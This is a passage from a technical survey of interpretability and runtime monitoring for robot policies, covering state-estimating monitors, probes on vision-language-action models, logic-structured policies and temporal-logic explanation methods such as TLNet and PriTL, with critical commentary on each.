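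Some evidence suggests that these probabilities can be accurate when the model is good. *Runtime Verification with State Estimation* (Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues, 2011) tested the idea on a simulated Mars rover, with the requirement that every command eventually succeeds without first failing. It used a hidden Markov model, in which unseen states follow one another at random and each produces observable events with certain probabilities. The algorithm tracks the hidden state together with the progress of the requirement, and when an event is missing, it averages over the events that could have occurred.

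They generated 200 traces averaging 587 events, learned the model's probabilities from half of them and tested the model on the rest. With 47% of the events removed, they grouped traces by their predicted probability of meeting the requirement and compared each group's average prediction with the share of its traces that met it. The average gap was 0.0205, compared with 0.3135 for a check that ignored the missing events.

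The test conditions favored the monitor, however. The monitor had the position and length of each gap, and Stoller and colleagues used the complete traces to work out which command each gap belonged to. They also chose the number of hidden states and the structure of the model by hand. The score measures whether the probabilities are right on average, so a monitor could score well while giving inconclusive probabilities for many individual traces.

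The calculations become much harder when part of the system has no known probabilities. For example, the driver of the ground vehicle may cross the runway, and nobody may know how often drivers do this. A cautious monitor then has to account for every possible series of choices, each of which leads to its own belief. Junges and colleagues construct systems with 2*n* + 1 states for which the monitor must track 2ⁿ beliefs, so a system with 41 states can require over a million. Dropping small probabilities to reduce the computation isn't safe. In one of their examples, rounding a probability of 1/4 down to zero makes the monitor treat the next observation as impossible.

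They also give an algorithm that avoids this explosion. It copies the model once for each time step, sends every path that contradicts the observations back to the start, and computes the highest probability of ending in a risky state. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but its memory use grows with the length of the trace, which is a drawback for a robot that runs all day.

Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, study models whose transition probabilities are uncertain. They learn an interval for each probability from simulated runs, and the monitor reports the highest risk that any model within those intervals allows. If the true system is one of those models, the monitor never reports less risk than an ideal monitor with the same observations would. The ideal monitor can still be wrong about a particular run, because it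 cannot observe the state either. Their method needs the list of states and possible transitions in advance.

Models can be wrong in ways that no interval covers. *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems* (Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, 2021) builds monitors from a requirement and a full or partial model. These monitors can also check whether the incoming trace fits the model's assumptions. If it doesn't, engineers would have reason not to trust the state estimate.

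The camera car's belief update also needs the probability of an observation given the state, which nobody can write down for a camera image. In the landing example, a perception module reduces the image to a reported position, and the model includes how often that position is wrong. Engineers would need a similar module to estimate *d* and μ, and data on its errors.

A good estimate of *d* and μ would also make it possible to run each neuron's tree directly, without the response classifier. The neuron's actual response would then be a check on the tree. A response far from the leaf's prediction would mean that the estimate is wrong, the tree fits badly at that leaf, or the network is behaving in a new way.

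### Writing rules about what the sensors deliver

Rules can avoid the hidden state by using only observable quantities. For the pendulum, "θ̇ ≤ −0.33" could become "the measured angle fell by at least 0.0165 between the last two images". The measured angle fell by 0.03, so this condition holds. Because it is about the measurements themselves, it can be checked without a belief or a tolerance, and sensor error cannot leave it undecided.

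But it remains true even if the rod's real velocity was only −0.2. A requirement usually concerns the real rod or car, so a rule about measurements can hold while the requirement fails. Skurka and colleagues make the same point about the landing plane, where the risk of a collision depends on the vehicles' real positions but the monitor has only their perceived positions. They also say that, in general, nobody can translate the requirement into observations without losing precision.

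A monitor can also learn to predict danger directly from observations, without modeling the states in between. Engineers then don't have to build a model, but Skurka and colleagues argue that such monitors typically need a lot of data and often have low accuracy. In their experiments, model-based monitors did better with the same amount of training data. They designed the model-based method they tested, so independent comparisons would be useful.

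Rules about observations are easier to read for some sensors than for others. For HalfCheetah, they are the same as rules about the state. For the driving policy, a rule about raw pixels would be decidable but meaningless to most readers. A rule such as "the left lane marking is visible" is easier to understand, but as with learned visual predicates, a program has to find the marking in the image and can make mistakes.

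## Grounding symbols in images for larger policies

A person can read the eight small trees that describe one of the driving networks above. OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model (VLA) with seven billion parameters, turns a camera image and a written command into movements of a robot arm. Its language backbone produces 33 successive hidden states of 4,096 numbers each, so one tree per number would require more than 135,000 trees.

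Researchers have tried several ways of getting predicates out of larger networks, which differ mostly in who or what supplies the meaning.

| Method | Input | Output | Training labels | Likely point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees on a bottleneck layer | Responses in one narrow layer | Threshold rules about the state | Recorded state variables | Too many rules to read |
| Probes | All the numbers in a hidden layer | Truth values of predicates chosen beforehand | The true value of each predicate at each time step | The policy may not use the predicate |
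| Hidden predicates, named later | Neuron activations over many images | Rules about thresholded neurons | Image classes, then names from a person | The name may not fit the neuron |
| Policies built like logic | The observation, through an encoder | Actions and a logic program | Reward, or another policy's actions | Rounding the weights can change the policy |

### Trees on a bottleneck layer

Wang and colleagues suggest applying their tree method to a larger network at a bottleneck, a single layer that summarizes what the network has computed. They tried this on a Decision Transformer, which treats control as predicting the next item in a sequence of returns, states and actions. Their pretrained copy earns a reward of about 10,000 on HalfCheetah, while the best of their small networks averages about 5,800. They took the last hidden layer at the latest time step, kept the 128 numbers that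 the model uses to predict the action, and fitted trees to them. Three of the resulting rules are:

- vertical speed of the front tip ≤ −1.959 ∧ back shin angle ≤ −0.256
- back shin angular velocity ≤ −2.139 ∧ front thigh angle > −0.995
- back shin angular velocity ≤ −0.945 ∧ vertical speed of the front tip ≤ 0.109

These rules are as readable as those for the small networks, but there are far more of them. With up to eight leaves per tree, 128 trees can produce 1,024 rules.

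To get a smaller set, Wang and colleagues used principal component analysis, which replaces the 128 numbers with a few weighted sums that retain as much of their variance as possible. Four components account for 66.9% of the variance and ten for 82.1%. The researchers propose building the set of decision paths from these components and still using it to describe all 128 neurons. However, the analysis ranks components by variance, regardless of their effect on the robot. A reaction to a rare stumble adds little to the total variance, so the ten components could easily leave it out.

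Wang and colleagues call this a minimal experiment, and they leave open whether the smaller set of rules would be as informative. Neuron responses varied less within each decision path (0.007) than in any of the small networks, but there is no decision path accuracy for the Decision Transformer, so it is unclear how often its inferred rules are true. The trial shows that the trees can be fitted to a wider layer, but the policy observed HalfCheetah's usual 17 numbers, so the trial doesn't test whether the trees work on a policy that receives images.

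### Probes for chosen predicates

Researchers can also train linear probes, like those for OthelloGPT's board squares, to predict predicates about a robot's surroundings. A probe does a similar job to the response classifier, but it can combine thousands of numbers, and people choose the predicates instead of using the thresholds a tree finds.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, trained probes on all 33 hidden states of OpenVLA. The robot had ten simulated tasks from the LIBERO-Spatial suite, and in each it had to pick up one of two black bowls and put it on a plate. Programs with access to the simulator labelled every time step with 224 statements about objects, such as "the bowl is on the plate", and 12 about the action, such as "the gripper holds the bowl" or "the arm should move towards the plate". Lu and colleagues fitted one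 probe per layer for each group of statements:

$$\hat y = \sigma(Wh + b)$$

Here *h* is the hidden state, *W* and *b* are learned, and σ maps each output to a value between 0 and 1. Five successful episodes were recorded per task, and each episode was put entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Statements that were true in less than 1% or more than 99% of the training frames were dropped.

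Accuracy was above 0.90 in most layers and clearly lower in layer 0, which comes before the first transformer block. The results didn't show the pattern Lu and colleagues had expected, in which early layers would be better for statements about objects and later layers for statements about actions.

It is hard to say how good 0.90 is because Lu and colleagues give no baseline. If a statement is true in 5% of frames, a probe that always answers "false" is right 95% of the time. Layer 0 can serve as a rough baseline. A probe could learn to always answer "false" at any layer, using only *b*, so the better results in later layers suggest that those layers contain real information. Still, the tasks were easy. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that everything except the two bowls starts in the same place each time and that the destination is always the plate. A probe might predict "the bowl is on the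 plate" just from how far the arm has progressed through its routine.

Better experimental design can improve some of this. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), which probes a vision-language model on images of construction sites, weights true and false examples equally and keeps paired images on the same side of each split. Without such precautions, it would be hard to trust probes as a warning system, the use that *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) proposes for them.

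### When the policy contains a fact but doesn't act on it

Even a perfect probe may reveal little about what the robot will do. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four policies in scenes with several objects within reach. They kept the scene fixed and changed the instruction to name a different object from the one usually paired with that scene.

In simulation, the policies went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the newly named one in only 0.5% to 13.0%. Results on real robots were similar. One policy, π0.5, went for the original object in 80.8% of trials and for the new one in 10.8%. Yet linear probes accurately recovered the new object from the policies' hidden layers, so an engineer who relied on such a probe to predict which object the arm would go for would usually be wrong.

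The policies did respond to language to some extent. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, π0.5's success rate fell from 98.0% to 11.7% on one set of tasks, but only from 98.8% to 66.4% on another. They point out that robot datasets often pair a scene with the same task repeatedly, so a policy can learn what to do from the scene alone.

A fact can be decodable from a network that doesn't use it. Suppose a toy network's hidden layer contains two numbers. The first, *h*₁, is 1 when the bowl is on the plate and 0 otherwise, and the second, *h*₂, is the height of the gripper. The rest of the network sets the arm's vertical command to −2*h*₂. A probe can predict "the bowl is on the plate" perfectly from *h*₁, but *h*₁ has no effect on the command.

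As with the Othello neurons, it takes an intervention to show whether the policy uses a fact. One way to intervene is to remove the direction that the probe relies on. If *w* is the probe's weight vector, the edited hidden state is

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

Then *w* · *h*′ is always 0, so the probe gives the same answer for every input. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) uses this check on probes that predict VLA actions. In the toy network, *w* = (1, 0), so the edit sets *h*₁ to 0 and the arm moves exactly as before.

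This test can also mislead. Suppose the robot always lifts its gripper after placing the bowl, so in every recording the bowl is on the plate exactly when the gripper is high. A probe for the bowl's position could then use only *h*₂ and still be perfectly accurate. Removing *h*₂ would change the arm's movement, and a researcher might conclude that the policy uses the bowl's position when it uses the gripper's height. The only remedy is to collect recordings in which the two vary independently. A researcher could also make the opposite mistake if the network stores the same fact in several directions, because removing one of them may change nothing even though the policy depends on the fact.

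The choice of replacement also matters. *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced a policy's latent content, the internal numbers behind its look-ahead, in 2,402 simulated episodes. The policy succeeded 2,255 times with the right content, 2,218 times with content from a different episode, and 2,170 times with random numbers. It still succeeded in about 90% of episodes with random numbers, so it uses this content only a little. Content from another episode is wrong but realistic, and it lowered the success rate by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for random numbers. This suggests that random numbers did some of their damage by being unusual, not just by removing information. For a similar reason, *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026), a study of how vision-language models interpret diagrams, replaced hidden states with the average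 hidden state over its whole dataset.

In a robot, an edit also affects later time steps, because it changes the action, which changes the state, which changes the hidden layer at the next step. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, therefore use probes to predict how a physical quantity will develop under a proposed series of actions. They also derive a way to steer the policy so that the quantity's expected future value moves steadily in one direction. They validated this in a controlled setting, then looked for the same structure in a pretrained VLA. Steering could be a stronger test of a predicate than deletion, because we can predict how the behaviour should change, not only that it should.

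### Hidden predicates that get their names later

Probes require a list of predicates in advance. *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks* (Geng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents NeuroLogic, a method for image classifiers that starts from the neurons instead and interprets the predicates at the end.

NeuroLogic begins by recording which neurons are active for each class of image. If the threshold is 95%, a neuron counts as "on" for dogs when at least 95% of dog images activate it and "off" when at least 95% leave it inactive. Anything in between stays undetermined. From this pattern, Geng and colleagues select the neurons that are specific to dogs. They then go back one layer and find the neurons that contribute most to those, where a contribution is a neuron's activation times the weight of its connection, averaged over images. Each of these earlier neurons gets a learned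 threshold, which turns it into a hidden predicate: true when the activation is above the threshold and false otherwise. The method then learns rules from the data, which can take a form such as

$$(P_1 \land P_2 \land P_3) \lor P_4 \Rightarrow \text{dog}$$

At this stage nobody knows what *P*₁ means. In a small, fully connected network, it corresponds to inequalities on the inputs, which Geng and colleagues can approximate with single-variable thresholds like those in a decision tree. In a deep image network such as ResNet, the inequalities would be too complicated to interpret, so Geng and colleagues instead look for regions of the image whose absence makes the predicate false. They collect these regions from many images and ask a person what the regions have in common. According to one of the resulting rules, ResNet classifies an image as a dog based on its "nose", "legs" and "ears".

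Naming is the weakest step. Regions that all contain a nose also contain a dark, round patch surrounded by fur, and the neuron may respond to that patch instead. Hiding part of an image can also create an input unlike any in the training data, much as random numbers do in a hidden layer. A fair test of the name "nose" would need new images, including some with dark, round patches that aren't noses.

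Robot policies add two difficulties. A policy outputs a steering angle rather than a class, so somebody would have to divide its actions into groups such as "left" and "right". The driving rules also depend on distances, whereas a nose is either visible or not. If covering the lane marking makes a predicate false, the neuron probably depends on the marking, but this doesn't show whether the threshold is 0.04 m or 0.4 m from the lane centre.

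A vision-language model could name the regions instead of a person. It would score each region against a list of candidate phrases and choose the best match. This would save a lot of work, but the model's mistakes would become part of the rules. Mistakes about spatial relations are a particular worry because robots use these relations constantly. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* attributes false alarms about workers being struck by machinery to learned associations between objects that often appear together, which outweigh the visual evidence of where the objects are. The diagram study, *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, found that hidden states can contain the relevant information even when the model's answers are wrong. A probe inside the vision-language model might therefore supply better labels than its written answers, though training the probe would also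 require labels.

### Policies that translate directly into logic

Another option is to train a policy that already has the structure of a logical formula. Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025), in *Neural DNF-MT*, do this with one layer of conjunctions followed by one layer of disjunctions, with one disjunction per action. (DNF stands for disjunctive normal form, an "or" of several "ands".) Every input lies between −1 for false and 1 for true, and each node computes

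$$\hat y = \tanh\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i + \beta\Big), \qquad \beta = \delta\Big(\max_i |w_i| - \sum_i |w_i|\Big)$$

With δ = 1 the node behaves like a conjunction, and with δ = −1 like a disjunction. For example, a conjunction with weights 6 and −6 has β = 6 − 12 = −6. If the first input is true and the second false, the sum is 6 + 6 − 6 = 6 and the output is almost exactly 1. Every other combination gives a sum of −6 or less, so the node represents "*x*₁ and not *x*₂".

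When the observation is more complicated, an encoder network in front of these layers converts it into values between −1 and 1, and an extra training loss pushes each value towards −1 or 1. This is predicate invention, since nobody specifies which predicates the encoder should produce. The policy learns from reward alone or, in one of the tasks, by imitating the action probabilities of an ordinary network.

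After training, Baugh and colleagues prune connections that the policy doesn't need and round the remaining weights to −6, 0 or 6. They prove that a node with such weights is equivalent to a logical rule. If the policy samples its actions from probabilities, they round only the conjunctions' weights and keep the probabilities in the program.

The average return per episode, where higher is better, shows what this translation costs:

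| Task | Observation | Before translation | After translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small corridor | Agent's position | −3.00 | −3.00 |
| Small corridor | Walls beside the agent | −9.34 | −9.61 |
| Blackjack | Cards | −0.068 | −0.099 |
| Taxi | A single state number | 7.42 | 7.60 |
| Door corridor | 3 × 3 grid of objects | −8.00 | −8.00 |

In the small corridor, hiding the state turns a deterministic rule into a probabilistic one. The corridor has four cells, and in one of them the actions "left" and "right" are swapped. If the agent knows its position, the extracted program is "go left in cell 1, otherwise go right", which reaches the goal in three steps. If the agent can only detect walls, the two middle cells look the same. When there is no wall on either side, the program goes left with probability 0.581 and right with probability 0.419, and it needs more than nine steps on average to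 reach the goal. This program describes the policy well, but it cannot identify which of the two middle cells the agent is in.

In blackjack, translating the trained network into a program changed the policy noticeably. The network disagreed with a reference strategy in 20.0% of states and the extracted program in 27.9%, while the win rate fell from 42.2% to 40.8%. One of the programs has 37 ordinary rules and 201 probabilistic ones, so it is hard to read.

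The taxi results are less clear. Baugh and colleagues couldn't train their model on this task directly, so they trained it to imitate another network. They report that translation hurt performance, although the average return in their table is slightly higher afterwards. The harm appears in unfinished episodes. When the rounded networks always took their most probable action, they failed to complete the task within 200 steps from an average of 3.3 of the 300 starting states.

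The door corridor is the only one of these tasks with invented predicates. Of 32 training runs, six failed to learn the task and 25 produced programs that solved it in the minimum number of steps. The remaining run learned the task but failed in translation, and its weights show why. The disjunction for "toggle the door" combined three conjunctions with weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33, which gives β = 2.05. For one observation, their values were about −0.51, 0.92 and −0.78, so the sum was

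$$1.29(-0.51) + 0.76(0.92) + 4.33(-0.78) + 2.05 \approx -1.3$$

and "toggle" was false. The second conjunction was true, but its small weight meant that it hardly counted. Rounding made all three weights equal to 6:

$$6(-1) + 6(1) + 6(-1) + 12 = 6$$

Now "toggle" was true. Since "turn right" was also true, the program called for two actions at once.

When the translation works, people can edit the policy as well as read it. Baugh and colleagues changed the door corridor so that the agent had to toggle the goal instead of moving onto it. The ordinary network failed without retraining. With the translated policy, they could rewrite a few rules by hand, convert the program back into a network and solve the new task in the minimum number of steps.

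The invented predicates are harder to carry over to camera images. In the door corridor, each of the nine grid cells encodes an object, such as a wall or a door, and whether it is open or closed. Baugh and colleagues can therefore search for the smallest set of grid conditions that defines a predicate. Raw pixels don't allow such a readable definition, so somebody would have to name the encoder's predicates by using probes or masking parts of the image, and the names could be wrong in the same ways.

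## Describing behaviour over time with temporal logic and finite-state machines

Even a perfectly named predicate describes only one moment. Temporal logic can directly express requirements such as "reach the goal at some point, and never touch the wall", which no single-step rule can express because whether a run satisfies them depends on all of its time steps. Finite-state machines instead describe how a policy's memory changes from one step to the next.

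### "Always", "eventually" and robustness

Temporal logic adds operators for time to the usual ∧, ∨ and ¬. The formula F φ, "eventually φ", is true if φ holds at one or more steps of a trajectory, and G φ, "always φ", is true if φ holds at every step. The formula φ U ψ, "φ until ψ", is true if ψ holds at some step and φ holds at every step before it.

In signal temporal logic (STL), predicates compare real-valued signals with thresholds, so we can measure how much a trajectory satisfies or violates a formula. This signed margin is the formula's robustness. For a predicate, it is the signed distance to the threshold. Negation flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the minimum over time, and "eventually" takes the maximum. Fronda and Abbas define the same quantities for a version of STL whose formulas refer to the past in *Differentiable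 Inference of Temporal Logic Formulas* (2022).

Suppose a robot must always stay at least 1 m from a wall and eventually come within 0.5 m of its goal. Its run has three steps:

| Step | Distance to wall | Margin (distance − 1) | Distance to goal | Margin (0.5 − distance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 3.0 | −2.5 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The "always" part has robustness min(0.8, 0.2, 0.5) = 0.2, and the "eventually" part has max(−2.5, −0.9, 0.1) = 0.1. The whole formula has the smaller value, 0.1, so the run satisfies it by a margin of 10 cm. If the robot had been 0.7 m from the wall at step 1, the robustness would have been −0.3, even though the robot still reached the goal.

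### How TLNet finds a formula for a policy

Yuasa, Sreenivas and Tran (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Generation of Explanations for Robot Policies with Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, summarize a whole policy in one formula. Their method, TLNet, is a small network whose weights correspond to parts of a formula. They train it to distinguish the policy's trajectories from those of a random walk, then read the formula off the weights. The method does not use the policy's own neurons, so the formula describes only the policy's behaviour.

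Every TLNet formula has the form "eventually (task) and always (constraint)":

$$\phi = 0.5\,F\Big(\bigwedge_i \bigvee_j w^F_{ij}\,\psi_j\Big) \;\wedge\; 0.5\,G\Big(\bigwedge_i \bigvee_j w^G_{ij}\,\psi_j\Big)$$

The ψⱼ are predicates that people choose beforehand, together with their negations, and the weights *w* express how important each one is. Eight predicates require learning 256 weights. This form can describe many robot tasks, but it cannot specify that one event must follow another. "Pick up the key and later open the door" would need one "eventually" inside another, F(key ∧ F door).

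Plain robustness is awkward for training because a minimum depends on a single time step. Yuasa and colleagues scale the margins to a common range, so that metres and other units are comparable, and replace the minimum with a weighted average that favours low values:

$$\frac{\sum_t w_t\, r_t\, e^{-r_t/\sigma}}{\sum_t w_t\, e^{-r_t/\sigma}}$$

Here *r*ₜ is the margin at step *t*. A smaller σ brings the average closer to the minimum but makes training less stable. Yuasa and colleagues use σ = 0.5. "Or" and "eventually" use the same expression with the opposite sign in the exponent.

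That value makes "always" much more lenient than the word suggests. If the scaled margins in the example above were 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5, the average would be 0.39 instead of 0.2. A trajectory of 101 steps could have a margin of 0.5 at 100 of them and −1, the worst possible violation, at the other. The average would be about +0.25, so TLNet would treat the "always" clause as satisfied, even though the printed formula is violated when evaluated in the ordinary way.

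Simplification happens in three places. Before training, a filter removes predicates that behave alike in both groups of trajectories. For each predicate, it computes the shares of each group's trajectories in which the predicate is always, sometimes and never true. It then compares the two groups' shares by cosine similarity and drops the predicate if the similarity is 0.99 or more.

During training, the loss for a trajectory with robustness *r* is

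$$e^{-\zeta\, l\, r} + \text{penalties}$$

where *l* is 1 for the policy and −1 for the random walk, and ζ is a constant. One penalty discourages the same predicate from appearing in both the task and the constraint. The other discourages it from appearing in several "or" groups of the same clause.

After training, TLNet repeatedly removes the smallest remaining weight, rescales the others and trains again. The limit is between 20 and 34 rounds, but TLNet stops early if the task or the constraint has only one weight left, so neither disappears.

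### What TLNet found

Yuasa and colleagues tested seven policies in three simulated environments. Five play capture-the-flag on a grid, controlling a blue agent against a red one that follows a fixed strategy. In Fetch Push, a robot arm must push a block to a target without disturbing an obstacle. In Robot Navigation, a robot must reach a goal while another robot chases it. For each policy, the researchers collected 500 of its trajectories and 500 from a random walk, then used 80% for training and 20% for evaluation. They repeated the fit ten times from random starting weights. The table below gives the most frequent formula for each policy, the share of runs that produced it and the average accuracy on the evaluation trajectories.

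| Policy | Eventually | Always | Runs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag game, red goes for the blue flag | Blue at red flag | Blue at red flag (0.30) or red not at blue flag (0.70) | 60% | 0.95 |
| Same, but blue was trained without a reward for eliminating red | Blue at red flag | Blue at red flag (0.31) or red not at blue flag (0.69) | 80% | 0.95 |
| Flag game, red hunts blue | Blue at red flag | Blue at red flag (0.33) or blue away from red (0.67) | 70% | 0.94 |
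| Flag game, red patrols a boundary | Blue at red flag | Blue at red flag (0.52) or red outside blue territory (0.48) | 70% | 0.95 |
| Flag game, red mixes hunting and capturing | Blue at red flag | Blue at red flag (0.44) or red not at blue flag (0.56) | 60% | 0.87 |
| Fetch Push | Block at target | Gripper at block (0.41) or block at target (0.59) | 100% | 0.99 |
| Robot Navigation | Robot at goal | Robot not at chaser | 70% | 0.97 |

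The tasks are all correct. The Fetch Push constraint, however, is missing the condition that the gripper must not touch the obstacle. Yuasa and colleagues think that the gripper touched it too rarely in their data. The filter alone could produce this result. If the policy never touches the obstacle and the random walk touches it in a share *p* of its trajectories, the similarity is

$$\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{(1-p)^2 + p^2}}$$

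which stays above 0.99 until *p* reaches about 12%. Below that, the filter would delete the obstacle predicate before training begins. A safety property that even a random walk usually satisfies can't appear in the explanation, however carefully the policy respects it.

The weights are the least certain part of the formulas. Yuasa and colleagues attribute the difference between the weights of 0.70 and 0.56 for "red not at blue flag" to a more defensive policy in the first game than in the mixed one. They also regard the nearly identical weights in the first two rows as correct, because blue has to defend its flag whether or not it earns a reward for eliminating red. Both interpretations are plausible, but Yuasa and colleagues don't report how much the weights vary between runs.

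### Conciseness, consistency and strictness

Accuracy doesn't show whether a formula is readable, so Yuasa and colleagues add three scores between 0 and 1. Each is an average over the two clauses, and a missing clause counts as 0.

Conciseness is 1/*m* for a clause with *m* predicates. Consistency compares the runs: it is the share of runs that produced the most common version of a clause, divided by the number of different versions. For example, if seven of ten runs agree on a clause and the other three agree on another, the clause scores 0.7/2 = 0.35. Strictness is

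$$\frac{1}{P - C + D}$$

where *P* is the number of available predicates including negations, *C* the number of "ands" in the clause and *D* the number of "ors". It rewards "and" because each additional condition makes a formula harder to satisfy.

Yuasa and colleagues compare TLNet with three other ways to learn such formulas. NN-TLI removes every weight that doesn't affect accuracy, STONE keeps only the three or five largest weights, and the last baseline grows a decision tree whose tests are STL formulas. These are the ranges over the seven policies:

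| | TLNet | NN-TLI | STONE, 3 weights | STONE, 5 weights | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | 0.38–0.47 | 0.12–0.31 | 0.20–0.25 | 0.16–0.30 | 0.12–0.50 |
| Consistency | 0.27–1.00 | 0.05–0.28 | 0.08–0.50 | 0.09–0.53 | 0.50–1.00 |
| Strictness | 0.10–0.12 | 0.05–0.11 | 0.05–0.07 | 0.05–0.10 | 0.04–0.12 |
| Accuracy | 0.87–0.99 | 0.89–0.97 | 0.88–0.97 | 0.88–0.97 | 0.89–0.99 |

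The conciseness scores do not match their definition. All ten Fetch Push runs produced a task with one predicate and a constraint with two, so the score should be (1 + 1/2)/2 = 0.75. The published value is 0.42, which is (1/2 + 1/3)/2, the result of adding one to each count. The scores for Robot Navigation and for STONE fit the same pattern, so the comparison between those methods probably still holds, but the absolute values are too low.

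Much of TLNet's lead over STONE comes from the scoring rule that a missing clause counts as 0. For Robot Navigation, STONE always returned "eventually, robot at goal". This formula is shorter than TLNet's, but it scores about half as high on both conciseness and strictness because it has no constraint, while TLNet's pruning always keeps at least one. The scores reward formulas that have both a task and a constraint, but they don't measure whether the constraint is true of the policy or useful to a reader.

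In an ablation on the first flag game, removing the filter lowered conciseness from 0.41 to 0.29 and consistency from 0.33 to 0.17. Removing the penalties lowered consistency to 0.23. Removing pruning had the largest effect, lowering conciseness to 0.15 and accuracy from 0.95 to 0.78.

### An explanation relative to a random walk

TLNet's formula explains how the policy differs from a random walk. For most of these policies, reaching the goal is enough to distinguish them from one. In Robot Navigation, STONE's formula without a constraint had an accuracy of 0.96, compared with 0.97 for TLNet's. When red hunts blue, STONE's "eventually, blue at red flag" was as accurate as TLNet's full formula, at 0.94. So the data provide little support for the constraints in these two cases, even though the constraints make sense to someone who knows the task.

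Fronda and Abbas observed the same problem with other inference methods, where different formulas classified the data about equally well. They argue that this makes it less reasonable to treat the formulas as explanations. Their method, a recurrent network called FERNN, learns which operators to use as well as which predicates, so it doesn't need a fixed form such as "eventually and always". This makes it more expressive, but it also has to choose among more formulas using the data.

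Comparing against a more competent policy could help. Yuasa and colleagues replaced the random walk with an agent that always takes the action the policy considers least likely, and the scores hardly changed, but this agent is still incompetent. If the comparison policy reached the goal but sometimes hit the chaser, "robot at goal" would no longer separate the groups, so the constraint would have to separate them.

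The predicates are also evaluated on the true state, such as the actual distance between gripper and block. TLNet could therefore describe the camera car's simulated runs, but it would need a state estimate to describe runs on the road. Yuasa and colleagues leave sensor noise and partial observability to future work.

### Separating good strategies from bad ones

When chance affects the outcome, one trajectory may reveal little about the policy. A good policy can slip into a hole and a bad one can get lucky. Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, therefore learn formulas about probabilities. For example,

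$$\mathbf{P}_{>0.9}\,[\,F(\text{coffee} \wedge F\,\text{office})\,]$$

means that the robot gets coffee and then reaches the office with a probability above 0.9.

The tool PriTL needs two groups of Markov chains, one for good strategies and one for bad ones. A Markov chain is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. A decision process becomes a Markov chain once a policy chooses the actions. PriTL goes through temporal formulas from shortest to longest. For each formula, it computes the lowest probability *p* of satisfying it among the good chains and the highest probability *n* among the bad ones. If *p* − *n* exceeds a tolerance of 0.05, PriTL returns the formula with the threshold (*p* + *n*)/2. If no single formula works, it tries to combine several with "and" and "or".

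The main tests use a slippery 8 × 8 grid called Frozen Lake, with campsites *a* and *b* and several holes. The agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. Roy and colleagues trained ten strategies on a correct task and ten on incomplete versions of it:

| Good strategies learned to | Bad strategies learned to | PriTL's formula |
|---|---|---|
| reach *a* and avoid holes | reach *a* | P > 0.76 [always no hole] |
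| reach *a* and avoid holes | do only one of the two | P > 0.76 [no hole until *a*] |
| reach *a*, stay there and avoid holes | reach *a* and avoid holes | P > 0.49 [eventually always *a*] |
| reach both *a* and *b* and avoid holes | reach only one of them and avoid holes | P > 0.5 [eventually *a*] and P > 0.99 [eventually *b*] |

The first formula leaves out "reach *a*" because the bad strategies do that too. As with TLNet, the result describes only how the good strategies differ from the bad ones. The threshold of 0.76 is a midpoint between the two groups, so changing only the bad strategies would change it.

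PriTL's preference for short formulas can leave out an important detail. In another test, the task was to reach *a* and then *b*, and the bad strategies were less reliable versions of the good ones. PriTL returned only "eventually *b*" with ten chains, and "eventually *a*, and eventually *b*" with more, which still does not specify the order.

If a single probabilistic formula within PriTL's limits on size and nesting separates the groups, PriTL is guaranteed to return a shortest one. It can also show that no such formula exists, as it did for two versions of a secret-sharing protocol with more than five secrets. These guarantees require a complete Markov chain with known probabilities and labelled states. The Frozen Lake samples have at most a few thousand states in total, but nobody can list all the states and images a driving policy might encounter.

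A related method learns requirements instead of describing policies. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) have a person label short executions as acceptable or not. The learner keeps every formula that fits the labels, then asks about an execution that one of these formulas accepts and another rejects. A simulated teacher provided all the answers in the experiments. For a delivery robot, 16 labels were enough to find the rule "after every pickup there is a later delivery, with no other pickup in between".

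The method can't be applied to a policy just by using the policy to answer the questions, because a policy can show which executions it produces but not whether an execution is acceptable. One of the results is still relevant to extracted specifications. In a taxi environment, "eventually deliver" and "pick up, then eventually deliver" hold in exactly the same executions, because a taxi can't deliver a passenger it hasn't picked up. No amount of recorded behaviour from that environment could show which description is right.

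People can also start with their own formula and look for behaviour that matches it. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) presents an interface with drop-down menus that translates a user's question into temporal logic and retrieves matching video clips. For example, a user might ask for clips in which a car starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4. This avoids having to trust an inferred formula, but the user has to think of the right question.

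### Finite-state machines from recurrent policies

Temporal formulas describe a policy's observable behaviour, while a finite-state machine can describe the memory that produces it. The machine is always in one of a finite number of memory states. This work uses Moore machines, in which each memory state has an assigned action, and the current state and the new observation determine the next state.

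Memory can make up for a hidden state. In Baugh and colleagues' corridor, the agent that could only detect walls had to choose at random in the two middle cells, one of which swaps "left" and "right". A machine with three memory states can distinguish the two cells by what it has already done, so it can go right, then left, then right, and reach the goal in three steps.

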